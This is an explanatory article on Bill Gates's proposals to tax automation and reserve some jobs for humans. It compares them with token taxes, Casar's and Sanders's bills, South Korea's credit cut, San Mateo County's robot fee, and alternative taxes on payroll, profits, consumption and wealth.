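Automation makes many things cheaper, which also benefits people who lose their jobs. Tax Policy Center's *Would Bill Gates's proposed robot tax help workers?* gives the example of washing machines, which put many launderers out of work but helped millions of women to take paid jobs. Protecting the launderers' jobs would have held those women back. Quartz's *Lawrence Summers says Bill Gates’ idea for a robot tax* reports Summers's related objection that many other technologies, including Microsoft Word, help people work more effectively, and that taxing them would be a slippery slope.

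The speed of change Gates expects is a reason to give workers more time, but it doesn't justify permanently giving up the benefits of automation.

Society could also use the machine and compensate the people it displaces, which gets easier as machines get cheaper. With a $45,000 machine, the company saves $8,825, far too little to replace the clerk's $41,175 in take-home pay. With a $10,000 machine, it saves $43,825, which is enough. If the clerk then did other work worth more than $10,000 a year, there would also be enough to cover the lost taxes, and everyone could be better off than if the machine were banned.

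The government would have to actually make those payments, and money alone may not be enough. Gates describes work as a source of dignity and social connection, and the pandemic study gives this view some support. Etzioni's partial answer is to spend the revenue on retraining and on topping up the pay of displaced workers who end up in lower-paying jobs, so they would receive the money while working.

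A protected job might also lose its meaning. The health studies compare people who lost their jobs with people whose employers still needed them, so they don't show whether a clerk would feel useful processing invoices by hand if the law banned a machine that could do it in seconds. Some clerks would probably see their wages as welfare that required them to work fixed hours. This is less of a problem for caregivers, because a patient may want a person there however good the machine is.

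Finally, a country that holds back may lose business to countries that don't. Etzioni argues that a token tax would make Chinese AI models look cheaper and slow the US without slowing China. Likewise, a country that banned robots from making furniture would have to restrict imports or risk losing its factories to countries that allowed them. As with the tax, the danger is much smaller for work that can't move abroad, such as childcare.

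### Human Reserved jobs

An employer who pays the tax can still automate. Gates's August essay also proposes a stronger measure, keeping some work for people even if machines could do it, which he calls "Human Reserved." Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* (2026) explains his comparison with a nature reserve, where people could build roads but choose not to.

Gates got the idea partly from watching the caregivers who looked after his father, who died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. They understood what his father needed even when he couldn't express it, and Gates calls their care "irreplaceably human". He also thinks a robot shouldn't tell a patient that a disease is incurable, though he sees "no technical reason" why it couldn't. People usually justify human oversight of AI by pointing to its mistakes, an argument that weakens as AI improves, but Gates's argument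 would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes.

According to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*, Gates would protect jobs in two ways. He would reserve some work for humans permanently, and suggested childcare and jury service as examples of work people are clearly better suited to. He would protect other jobs temporarily because the people in them can't realistically change careers. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abbreviated version of his essay, Gates gives the example of a 55-year-old who has always worked in construction and might not find work in an elder care facility fulfilling. He would phase AI into some occupations over years or decades. In education and mental health care, a person would stay in charge and use AI to do more.

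Reserving a job for humans protects it even when a FICA-sized tax would not. In the earlier customer support example, where AI would halve the cost of the job, a reservation would keep the worker employed, but the employer or its customers would pay $26,912 more each year than if AI did the work. Because this cost would not appear in the government's budget, voters would find it hard to judge whether the protection was worth it.

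Gates told Axios that in "a very extreme form" he could imagine society initially reserving 40% of jobs for people, "But that's as high as I can get." In the US, that would be about 68 million jobs. If a person cost on average $10,000 a year more than a machine, the total extra cost would be $680 billion a year, or roughly 2% of the economy. That is more than the "little inefficiency" Gates thinks society can afford. According to GeekWire, he has discussed with the AI model Claude how to reach 40%, including through shorter workdays and earlier retirement, which would spread the remaining work among more people but not create more work.

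Gates admits he doesn't yet know who should decide which jobs to reserve for people, what criteria they should use, or how to stop companies from secretly using robots. The answers may differ by country. He thinks Japan, for example, might accept robots in elder care more readily because it has too few young caregivers.

### Who would do the reserved jobs?

Etzioni calls Gates's Human Reserved proposal his "best idea but his most privileged one". Etzioni supports it where human contact is the point of the work. He rejects it as a way to protect workers who would struggle to find other jobs, because the protection is temporary and makes the service more expensive.

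Etzioni argues that even in care work, reserving jobs for people doesn't provide people to fill them. Home health and personal care aides in the US earn a median of $34,900 a year, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 765,000 openings a year through 2034. A third of home care aides are immigrants, and tighter immigration enforcement could reduce their number. If the law kept machines out, the families who could pay most would get the available aides. Etzioni would use machines to cover the hours when no caregiver is there. He has an interest in that solution because he is on the board of the company that makes ElliQ, an AI companion for older people. Still, his point about the shortage is strong.

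Higher pay would help, and a tax on automation could fund it. The $7,650 charge on one machine would cover a raise for one aide from $34,900 to about $42,000, plus the employer's share of FICA on that raise. This would be close to what Gates suggested in 2017, but most of the money would not go to Social Security and Medicare.

Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI governance, thinks Gates has picked the wrong jobs to reserve for humans. In *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI"* (2026), she writes that humans should instead keep the job of responsibility, meaning that people should answer for every organization and what it does. This rule would make sense no matter how capable AI became. But it would protect relatively few jobs, since one manager can be responsible for the work of many machines.

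She describes the elderly care workers Gates praises as "literally breaking their backs" and warns against creating an underclass with permanently bad jobs. She wants the most profitable industries to spread enough of their wealth that every job has dignity and workers have good technology to help them. She agrees with Gates that governments should redistribute income, but she calls robots "uncountable" and would instead tax the people making the money.

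Bryson also questions whether this technology is different from earlier ones. She mentions research at the European Central Bank on whether generative AI is fundamentally different from the internet, and writes that there is no evidence so far that it is. If she is right, Gates's case for unusual protection is much weaker. The gap in young people's employment only partly supports his case.

### Does Gates still prefer taxes to bans?

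Gates told Delaney in 2017 that he preferred taxes to bans. He added that innovation takes many forms, and asked what one should call self-ordering at a restaurant. The difficulty of defining a robot is a good reason to prefer a tax. If the law wrongly treats an ordering screen as a robot, a tax makes the screen more expensive, while a ban removes it. A tax also lets companies automate when the savings are large.

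Permanently reserving some jobs for people can fit with that view if Gates limits it to work where the human presence itself matters. Taxing machine jurors, for example, would do little to satisfy a defendant who objects to being judged by machines. Temporary reservations are harder to reconcile with that view, because they protect jobs for the same economic reasons as the tax. Gates seems to have changed his mind on this point, perhaps because a FICA-sized tax won't keep a 55-year-old builder employed until retirement if machines become much cheaper.

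Gates could propose taxing automation in most occupations and reserving jobs only for the older workers who would find it hardest to switch to other work. Those reservations would end as the workers retired, much as the robot tax that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend would fall over time. But protecting only existing workers would not help the young people who seem to be losing out now, and it might lead companies to hire even fewer of them.

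### What Americans think

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a January Fox News poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 59% said so, while 33% thought the pace was right and 6% thought it was too slow. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), by the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Almost 75% wanted the government to act to prevent job losses.

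Many people also distrust the companies' motives. In a May poll, CBS News (2026) found that 78% of adults thought AI companies were trying to encourage replacing human workers, and 68% thought they were trying to make people's tasks easier.

Taxing AI companies is popular, especially when the question mentions how the government would spend the money. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports that 69% of US workers supported taxing large companies that replace workers with AI to pay for an unemployment fund. That was the least popular idea in the poll. Data for Progress, a progressive polling organization, found that 74% of voters would support a tax on AI companies to fund job training, and the same share would support one to create jobs. Support fell to 59% if the money paid for a universal basic income. This fits Gates's view that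 people value work as well as money, though some voters may think a basic income would cost too much.

Support seems lower when people choose policies from a list. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) asked 1,000 people in June to select every policy they wanted. Taxing AI companies and data centers to pay everyone a dividend came first, but only 39.9% chose it. Free retraining got 37.3%, and a ban on AI got 17.7%.

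It would probably be even harder to win support for Gates's own proposals than for a tax on AI companies. His FICA charge would fall on any employer that automated, including hospitals and small shops, and reserving jobs for people would raise prices for customers.

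## What have governments done or drafted?

No government levies payroll tax on machines. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax in 2017. South Korea's measure, which newspapers often call the first robot tax, only reduced a tax break. In the United States, the most detailed bill would tax AI companies' sales at rates far below FICA's. One California county has drafted a fee for businesses that replace workers with robots, but it would apply to few employers.

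### The European Parliament's 2017 vote

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a report asking the European Commission to propose laws on robots. Her draft would have made companies disclose how many smart robots they used and how much they had saved in social security contributions by using robots instead of people. Those savings are close to what Gates wants to recover. At US rates, the warehouse in the earlier example, which cut its payroll by $360,000, would have reported saving $27,540 on the employer share of FICA.

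In January 2017 the Parliament's legal affairs committee approved a version that suggested examining a tax on the work a robot performs, or a fee for using one, to support and retrain workers who lost their jobs. The committee did not propose a rate. On 16 February the full Parliament dropped the tax and passed the rest of the resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Delvaux blamed the center-right, liberal and conservative groups for ignoring the possible harm to jobs. Quartz published its interview with Gates the next day, so the members were not voting on his version of the idea.

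The European Parliament could not have created a robot tax by voting differently. It can ask the Commission to propose a law but cannot propose one itself, and EU tax laws generally need the agreement of every member country. Its resolution asked the Commission to monitor job trends and consider how robots might affect social security systems.

### South Korea's smaller tax credit

In August 2017 South Korea's government proposed reducing a tax credit that let companies subtract a percentage of the price of automation and other productivity-raising equipment from their tax bills. From 2018 the rate fell from 3% to 1% for large companies and from 5% to 3% for medium-sized ones, but stayed at 7% for small ones.

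The label "robot tax" is loose because the government was still paying companies to automate, but at a lower rate. A large company that bought a $200,000 robot lost $4,000 of credit but still received $2,000. It owed nothing on the robots it already had, and the credit was the same whether the new robot replaced ten workers or none. The company also lost the $4,000 only once, while FICA on one $50,000 job comes to $38,250 over five years.

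The extra revenue went into the general budget, not to displaced workers or pensions. The government temporarily raised the credit again for 2020 and merged it into a general investment credit in 2021.

Any effect on jobs would be hard to detect. The reduction in the tax credit was worth at most 2% of the equipment's price, and South Korea raised its minimum wage by 16.4% in January 2018, which gave some employers a much stronger reason to automate. If Korean factories respond to tax breaks as American ones did in the study by Curtis and colleagues, the smaller credit would have slightly reduced factory employment.

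### Casar's tax on AI sales

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 6 August. Its co-sponsors are Democrats Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs.

*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that under the bill, an AI company would pay either 2% of the value of the tokens it sells or 3% of its revenue from AI, whichever is higher. These rates would apply when unemployment is 5% or less, as it is now, and would rise as unemployment does.

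In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar said he chose two measures to stop companies from "gaming the system by rapidly changing the definition of a token". A company that stopped selling tokens and charged for each finished task instead might report no token sales, but it would still owe 3% of its revenue.

The token measure could matter when a company sells AI cheaply. A subscriber who pays $200 a month might use tokens that would cost $1,000 at the company's normal price. If the government valued them at that price, the token tax would be $20, compared with a $6 tax on the revenue. At these rates, the token tax exceeds the revenue tax only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue.

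The tax would fall mostly on AI companies, not employers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026), it covers companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and companies that sell access to them. Open-weight models need a different rule because anyone can download and run them. Rep. Greg Casar explains in his press release *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that a company deploying such a model would pay if it used the model to cut workforce costs.

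That rule is the part of the bill closest to Gates's proposal, but like a charge for layoffs, it depends on establishing why a company's workforce costs fell. A bank that runs an open-weight model also sells no AI, so the government would probably have to assign a value to the tokens the model processed.

Casar says the tax would save jobs by helping to offset the tax break companies get when they automate. At the starting rates, it would offset very little of that break. In the earlier customer support example, AI could do a $50,000 job for $26,913. If all of that went to an AI company, the 3% tax would be $807, about a tenth of the $7,650 in FICA on the job. The rate would have to be about 28% to match FICA.

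The revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and schools to create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. In The American Prospect, Casar compares the idea to Franklin Roosevelt's jobs programs in the 1930s. He is less keen than Gates on retraining. He told The New York Times that if retraining were the only response to mass unemployment, it would be like "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic."

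None of the tax would go directly to Social Security or Medicare, but people in the new jobs would presumably pay FICA. If $1 billion of the tax were all spent on wages and the employer share of FICA, it would fund about 18,600 jobs at $50,000 each, and those jobs would return $142 million to the trust funds. Raising $1 billion at the starting rate would take about $33 billion of AI sales.

Linking the tax rate to unemployment would make more money available when more people needed work, but unemployment is a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. It rose above 14% in April 2020 because of the pandemic, and a rule like this one would have raised the AI tax in response. The unemployment rate could also stay low while AI put many people out of work, since people who give up looking for a job do not count as unemployed.

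The House referred the bill to its Education and Workforce Committee and its Ways and Means Committee, which handles taxes. Digital Policy Alert's timeline lists no step after the introduction. Unless the bill passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire, and Casar will have to introduce it again in the new Congress, whose members Gates addressed in his December letter.

### Sanders's robot tax and wealth fund

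Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a robot tax in an October 2025 report titled *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers*. Large corporations would pay the tax, and the money would help workers harmed by AI. This was a recommendation, not a bill, and it left most of the hard questions unanswered. The report describes automation as technology that can do repetitive or mechanical tasks, like robots in factories. A tax law would need a narrower definition, because that description also covers a restaurant's dishwasher.

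Sanders's 2026 bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would put an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity". Osmonbekov describes this as a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in those companies. The bill justifies the tax by calling AI a public resource whose value comes from humanity's books, art, computer code and conversations. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the plan includes dividend payments and money for housing and other public needs.

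This tax does not depend on whether anyone loses a job, so it would not directly encourage employers to keep workers. It would also be a poor replacement for FICA in the near future, because FICA brings in money every month, while the fund's income would depend on how the companies performed. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that all three companies are unprofitable (xAI is now part of SpaceX). Until that changes, the fund would probably have to sell shares or find other money to pay dividends. But if AI became very profitable by replacing workers, the public would own a large part of the gains, including gains from foreign customers that an American payroll tax would miss.

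### Other bills in Congress

Two other senators want AI companies or data centers to pay more in taxes. According to Osmonbekov, Ron Wyden has proposed changing how AI data centers are taxed and adding an excise tax, with some of the money going to displaced workers. Elizabeth Warren would base part of a tax on the energy that data centers use. Energy use is easier to measure than displaced labor, but it is a bad guide to lost jobs, because a data center may use as much electricity making entertainment videos as it does replacing paralegals.

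Republicans have joined proposals that help workers without taxing AI. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, have proposed a tax credit for companies that train their workers in AI. The credit would cover 30% of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee a year. It would make retraining an employee for new work cheaper, but the company could still replace other workers.

Another bipartisan bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. Jacobs has co-sponsored a separate bill requiring large employers and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Neither bill would raise money, but both could make a tax per displaced worker more practical later by providing the kind of information it would need. That information could become less reliable, though, because a company that knew it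 might eventually owe tax on AI layoffs would have a reason to blame weak sales instead.

### San Mateo County's automation fee

San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, has come closest to charging employers for replacing workers. On 11 August 2026, its Board of Supervisors unanimously approved a resolution to regulate commercial humanoid robots, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026). On 15 September, the supervisors voted 4–0 to advance a draft ordinance covering unincorporated areas, which are outside the county's cities, according to The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026).

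Supervisor Ray Mueller, who wrote the proposal, made a local version of Gates's revenue argument. He told the Palo Alto Daily Post, in *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* (2026), that robots could take service jobs and leave the county providing more social services with a smaller tax base. KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots* reports that he also wanted permit revenue to help the county respond to lithium-ion battery fires, which burn hot and require special equipment.

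TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026) reports that the permit rules would require a business to submit a plan for any workers it replaces with robots. The business could move them to other jobs with at least equal pay, or give them 60 days' notice and severance. Otherwise it would pay a County Automation Impact Fee into a retraining fund.

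Press accounts give no amount for the fee, but the alternatives would limit how much it could raise. Suppose severance were four weeks' pay, or $3,846 for a worker on $50,000. If the fee were $7,650, most businesses would choose notice and severance, and the retraining fund would get nothing from them. The displaced worker might prefer the cash to a place on a retraining course. As described, the fee also seems to be due once per displaced worker, whereas FICA is due every year.

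Because the draft began partly as a fire measure, its definition of a robot suits fire safety better than job protection. A robot needs a permit only if it runs on a rechargeable lithium-ion battery, uses cameras or sensors, has some autonomy and works where employees or the public can go. A robotic arm that plugs into the wall would not need a permit, nor would an AI service that replaced an entire call center. The definition is easy to apply, though, and it avoids arguments about what counts as intelligence.

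There may be few robots to tax for some time. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED that humanoid robots capable of practical tasks are at least ten years away. But a local labor representative told the station that she was already seeing pilot projects in home cleaning, manufacturing and warehouses.

TechSpot reported in September that the county still had to adopt the ordinance after that month's vote, and that it would take effect 30 days after adoption. A business could still challenge the retraining fee in court by arguing that it is a tax and needs voter approval. California's constitution requires voters to approve local taxes, and it treats many local charges as taxes unless they cover the cost of a service or of regulation.

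### What states and cities have done

California considered something closer to Gates's idea soon after his first interview. In 2017 Jane Kim, then a San Francisco supervisor, started a campaign called the Jobs of the Future Fund to study a statewide payroll tax on employers that replace workers with machines. The tax never reached the ballot.

California has since restricted the use of AI in some jobs instead of taxing it. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law in September preventing administrators from replacing California State University faculty with AI. Another law requires public school employees and contractors to be human, and a third keeps licensed health workers in charge of clinical decisions. These laws resemble Gates's idea of Human Reserved jobs. They raise no revenue, and if AI becomes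 much cheaper than a teacher, the extra cost of employing human teachers will fall on the public budget.

San Francisco taxes some automated work at the same rate as human work, although it did not set out to protect jobs. Since 2020 it has taxed fares on rides from companies such as Uber, at a standard rate of 3.25%, and the tax also covers driverless cars. A $20 ride brings in 65 cents whether a person or a computer drives. This small example shows that taxing each unit of output can be simple when customers already pay per unit. But the tax does not replace payroll tax, because human drivers also owe self-employment tax on their earnings and driverless rides generate no equivalent.

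Many states still encourage spending on AI equipment. Ramzanali cites sales tax exemptions and property tax reductions for data centers, and $75 billion in federal tax breaks that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received in 2025. Of the 34 taxes in his survey, which range from local fees to federal income taxes, ten concern data centers. Only four are automation taxes on employers, including a robot tax, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers.

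### How the measures compare with a FICA charge

Casar's bill would raise money every year, as FICA does, but mostly from AI companies. Employers would pay San Mateo's fee, as they probably would Gates's charge, but the fee is unrelated to the payroll tax once collected on the replaced worker's wages.

| Measure | Tax base and rate | Who pays | Use of the money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICA charge on machines (Gates) | Work done by machines; 15.3% of an equivalent wage if both shares count | Probably the employer | Social Security and Medicare, if treated like FICA | Idea only |
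| European Parliament's robot tax | A robot's work or use; no rate | Robot owners | Support and retraining | Rejected 16 February 2017 |
| South Korea's credit cut | Equipment purchases; credit lower by 2 percentage points | Large and medium-sized companies | General budget | Took effect in 2018; a general credit replaced it in 2021 |
| Casar's bill | AI sales; 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, rising with unemployment | Mainly AI companies | Public jobs program | In House committees; expires 3 January 2027 |
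| Sanders's robot tax | Automation by large corporations; no settled rate | Large corporations | Workers harmed by AI | Recommendation from 2025 |
| Sanders's wealth fund | Major AI companies; 50%, once | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Dividends, housing and other public needs | Bill text released June 2026 |
| San Mateo County's fee | Workers replaced by certain robots; amount not reported | Businesses that choose the fee over redeployment or severance | Retraining | Advanced 4–0 on 15 September 2026; final adoption then pending |

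## Would a different tax work better?

Cutting the payroll tax on people would protect workers about as well as charging FICA on machines, and Congress wouldn't have to define a robot. But it would reduce revenue, which Gates wants to preserve. Higher taxes on profits, consumption or wealth could replace the money, although none of them would give employers much reason to keep a worker. A token tax, which Gates also supports, would protect jobs less and less as AI got cheaper.

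The table compares these policies with a FICA charge on machines. The last column shows whether each one avoids taxing machines and AI that don't replace workers.

| Policy | Effect on the choice between worker and machine | Revenue | How easy to avoid | Spares uses that replace nobody? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICA charge on machines | Decides close cases | Up to $7,650 a year per $50,000 job | Depends on the version | Yes, if based on lost payroll |
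| Token tax | Shrinks as AI gets cheaper | Depends on AI sales | Fairly easy | No |
| Slower write-offs | Small | About $36 billion a year at first | Easy for companies that rent AI | No |
| Lower payroll tax on people | Decides close cases | Loses about $107 billion a year per percentage point | Hard | Yes |
| Higher taxes on profits or capital gains | Very small | Large if AI is very profitable | Moderately easy | Only if they make no money |
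| Consumption tax | Very small | A rate of about 8% would match FICA | Hard | No |
| Wealth tax | None directly | $2 billion a year from 2% of a $100 billion fortune | Moderately easy | Yes |
| Public stake in AI companies | None directly | Depends on returns | Hard | Yes |

### How a token tax would work

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on AI tokens, set as a percentage of their sale price. At a rate of 10%, an AI company that billed $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. Following Korinek and Lockwood, they would tax only final consumers, so a company that bought a customer service chatbot would pay no tax on it. This tax could raise money, but it wouldn't discourage the company from replacing its staff. To discourage that, a token tax would have to cover business use, as Casar's bill does.

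A fixed charge per token would be harder to run than a percentage of the price, because tokens aren't a standard unit. Two models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the count also varies between languages. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for different families of models.

They also worry that AI companies would under-report their tokens. For example, a model may produce reasoning that the customer never sees, which makes the true count hard to check from outside. They propose that the cloud companies that run the models keep independent counts. If that failed, the government would charge for the average number of tokens that type of model uses. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings.

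Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax as easy to audit, which seems generous, since they also describe the first two methods as unsolved problems. The cloud company's count would not be independent either if the cloud company owned the AI company. A percentage tax on ordinary sales would avoid much of this trouble, because auditors could check customers' bills without counting tokens. They would still have to value AI sold as part of a larger software package.

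### Why a token is a poor measure of lost work

AI prices fall quickly. The price of matching GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index, which Etzioni cites in GeekWire. A 10% tax on that price would have dropped from $2 to less than a cent. If Congress had fixed the tax at $2, it would have ended up at almost 29 times the price.

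Etzioni argues that a token tax would tie funding for the safety net to token prices, which fall every year, while job losses rise. This overstates the danger to revenue, because people may use more AI as it gets cheaper. If prices fell to 1/280 of their earlier level and people used 280 times as many tokens, a 10% tax would raise as much as before.

The falling price is a bigger problem for protecting jobs. In the earlier customer support example, AI did a $50,000 job for $26,913, and a tax of about 28% would have matched the $7,650 in FICA. If the AI's cost fell to $5,000, the same rate would raise about $1,400, and matching FICA would take a rate of 153%.

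Etzioni also compares taxing tokens to taxing keystrokes, because both measure effort rather than job losses. A high school class working through calculus with an AI tutor uses tokens constantly, while a model that replaces a 40-person call center might use relatively few. If those 40 people earned $50,000 each, the government would lose $306,000 a year in FICA taxes. The government could exempt schools and hospitals from the token tax, but then a hospital that replaced its billing clerks with AI would pay nothing.

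### Private computers and foreign providers

A company can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines without buying any tokens. Irwin and colleagues have no ready solution, but they suggest research into an international register of advanced AI chips and ways to monitor how companies use them. A register might help tax authorities find a company's data center, but Etzioni points out that AI now runs on laptops and phones too.

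Irwin and colleagues would base the token tax on where the customer is, so an AI company couldn't avoid it by moving its servers or profits abroad. This is an advantage over a tax on profits. Etzioni replies that the tax can't be collected from servers in countries that refuse to take part, which would favor Chinese models.

Congress could reduce that advantage by making American businesses report and pay the tax on AI they buy abroad. Large companies would probably comply, since auditors can check their purchases. Enforcement would be much weaker for individuals and small firms, and it wouldn't help with Chinese models that American companies download.

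A tax on computing power would avoid the problem of counting tokens. Irwin and colleagues think it would be easier to audit, but note that if engineers halved the computing a model needed to write the same website, the tax would halve too, even though the AI was replacing just as much work. Brookings objects that a compute tax would discourage investment in data centers, and compares it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* makes the same argument. Their objection also applies to taxing business use of tokens, though less directly, since that tax falls on using AI rather than building the capacity to run it.

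### Slower write-offs and cheaper training

Congress could reverse the 2025 law and again make companies deduct the cost of equipment over several years. Going by the Congressional Research Service's estimates, this would add about $1,250 a year to the cost of a machine that costs $50,000 a year to use. That would save a job only if the machine was already almost as expensive as the worker.

The official estimate that Brosy reports implies the change would raise about $36 billion a year over the first decade, as much as FICA raises on 3.4 million jobs paying $70,000. But companies that rent AI would still deduct their fees immediately. The change would also affect equipment that doesn't replace workers, and Curtis and colleagues' study suggests it would eliminate some factory jobs.

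Another option is to keep the write-off and improve the tax treatment of training. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal by Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a research group that favors free markets. Employers can currently give each worker up to $5,250 a year tax-free for education. Sharfuddin would remove that limit and let companies deduct all job-related training immediately.

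If an employer pays for a $10,000 course and no other exemption applies, the $4,750 above the limit counts as pay. The employer and the worker together owe $727 in FICA on it, so payroll tax applies to retraining the worker but not to replacing her. Removing the limit would fix that at a modest cost in revenue, but it wouldn't help a worker the company had already decided to let go.

### Lower payroll tax on people

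If Congress abolished FICA and a worker on $50,000 kept the same take-home pay, the employer's cost would fall from $53,825 to $46,175. The employer would then replace the worker only if a machine cost less than $46,175. The same would be true if Congress kept FICA and charged the employer both shares of it on the machine.

A payroll tax cut is much simpler to run than a robot tax. The government wouldn't need to estimate a robot's wage, and a company would owe nothing extra for a tool that replaced nobody. Lower payroll taxes would also make American workers cheaper compared with workers abroad, whereas a robot tax gives companies another reason to move work offshore.

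The drawback is that each percentage point cut from the Social Security tax would lose about $107 billion a year in revenue. To raise that much, a FICA charge on robots would have to cover ten million replaced jobs paying $70,000 each. Most of the cut would also go to jobs that no machine currently threatens.

Targeted tax credits would cost far less than cutting payroll tax for everyone. Anthropic (2026) proposes multi-year credits for companies that adopt AI and move their workers into substantially different roles. It acknowledges that such credits can prop up unproductive companies and attract fraud. Some of the money would also go to employers that would have kept their workers anyway.

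### Is it better to tax use or profits?

Gates hasn't always treated a tax on robots and a tax on the profits from automation as alternatives. He was open to both in 2017, according to ITPro's *Robot workers should pay their fair share in tax, says Bill Gates*. According to Axios, he would tax the use of robots to weaken the incentive to automate.

A tax on profits would barely weaken the incentive to automate. If a $50,000 machine replaces a worker who costs $53,825, the company gains $3,825 before tax. It keeps $3,022 of that at today's 21% corporate rate and would keep $2,486 at 35%, so it would automate in both cases.

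Raising the corporate rate could even favor machines that companies buy with borrowed money. In the earlier example of a $415,000 robot, deducting $85,000 of loan interest saved the employer $17,850. At a 35% rate, it would save $29,750. Congress would have to limit interest deductions at the same time to avoid this.

Gates's reason is therefore sound when the worker and the machine cost about the same. It matters much less when AI can do the job for half the price, because the employer would automate even with a FICA-sized charge. The choice then depends mainly on which tax raises more money. If AI does a $50,000 job for $26,913 and the company keeps the savings, corporate tax brings in $5,652, about three-quarters of the lost FICA. If competition forces the company to pass the savings to customers, corporate tax brings in nothing extra, while a charge on the machine still raises $7,650.

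This is probably a better argument for taxing use than the one Gates gives, and it also applies to AI companies. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic and most other companies focused only on building AI models as "hugely unprofitable", and reported that Anthropic expected to break even by the end of 2028. Before then, a tax on sales would raise money but a tax on profits would not.

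Casar told DealBook, in the interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, that he would tax AI directly because the tax base would grow with unemployment, while corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. But AI use can also grow without causing unemployment. A general profits tax has the advantage of reaching whoever ends up with the gains, including chipmakers and employers.

Large companies can avoid taxes by reporting their profits in low-tax countries. Anthropic's 2025 paper describes a proposal by the tax expert David Gamage to tax a multinational and its subsidiaries as one company, dividing its profits among countries according to where its customers are. That would remove much of the benefit of moving profits abroad.

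Capital gains tax is easier to delay, because investors usually owe it only when they sell. Its revenue also depends heavily on a few people. According to Fortune (2026), the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, estimates that people earning more than $10 million a year pay 40% of it. He would tax capital gains more heavily and exempt people earning under $100,000 from federal income tax. Those workers and their employers would still owe FICA, so employing them would cost the same.

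### A consumption tax

Most rich countries have a value-added tax, a form of consumption tax. Each company pays the tax on its sales and claims back the tax on its purchases. At a 10% rate, an employer would pay $5,000 in tax on a $50,000 machine and then claim back the $5,000. The machine would still cost $50,000 and the worker $53,825, so the employer would have no new reason to keep the worker.

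If Congress used the money to cut payroll taxes, machines would lose only part of their tax advantage, because workers would want higher pay to cover higher prices.

A consumption tax of about 8% could replace FICA. That figure is based on Korinek and Lockwood's 37.5% rate for replacing all US taxes, of which FICA makes up a little over a fifth. A value-added tax, which is one form of consumption tax, is difficult to evade because business customers want receipts to reclaim the tax. Anthropic's 2025 paper quotes the economist John Horton, who calls value-added taxes "to an extent, self-enforcing."

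A consumption tax would apply to an AI tutor as well as to goods made by robots, but it wouldn't single out either. Its main drawback is that poorer households would pay a larger share of their income, because they spend more of it. Retired people would also pay the tax, so some would in effect help fund their own Social Security benefits.

### Gates on taxing the very rich

Gates now also wants governments to tax very large fortunes. He argues that a world with AI will need changes to the tax system, including "the ability to tax billionaires" (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates believes a billionaire's tax is the only option*). He told The Financial Times that governments have the main responsibility for inequality and that voluntary giving can't serve as the safety net.

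A tax on shareholders' wealth would collect some of the gains from AI even if the shareholders never sold their shares. Pringle notes that the richest 1% of Americans own more than half of the US stock market. A wealth tax wouldn't affect an employer's choice between a worker and a machine, or raise the price of AI that helps a doctor or a student.

A 2% annual tax on a $100 billion fortune, about the amount Gates is giving away, would raise $2 billion a year, as much as FICA on about 187,000 jobs paying $70,000. Much of this wealth is in shares, so the revenue could fall sharply in a bad year for the stock market. It would also be unwise to rely for long on the fortune of someone who plans to give it away.

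Valuing private companies is difficult, and rich people can move. Pringle reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt have moved to states with more favorable taxes while California considers a billionaire tax. A federal tax would be harder to escape, because the US taxes its citizens even when they live abroad.

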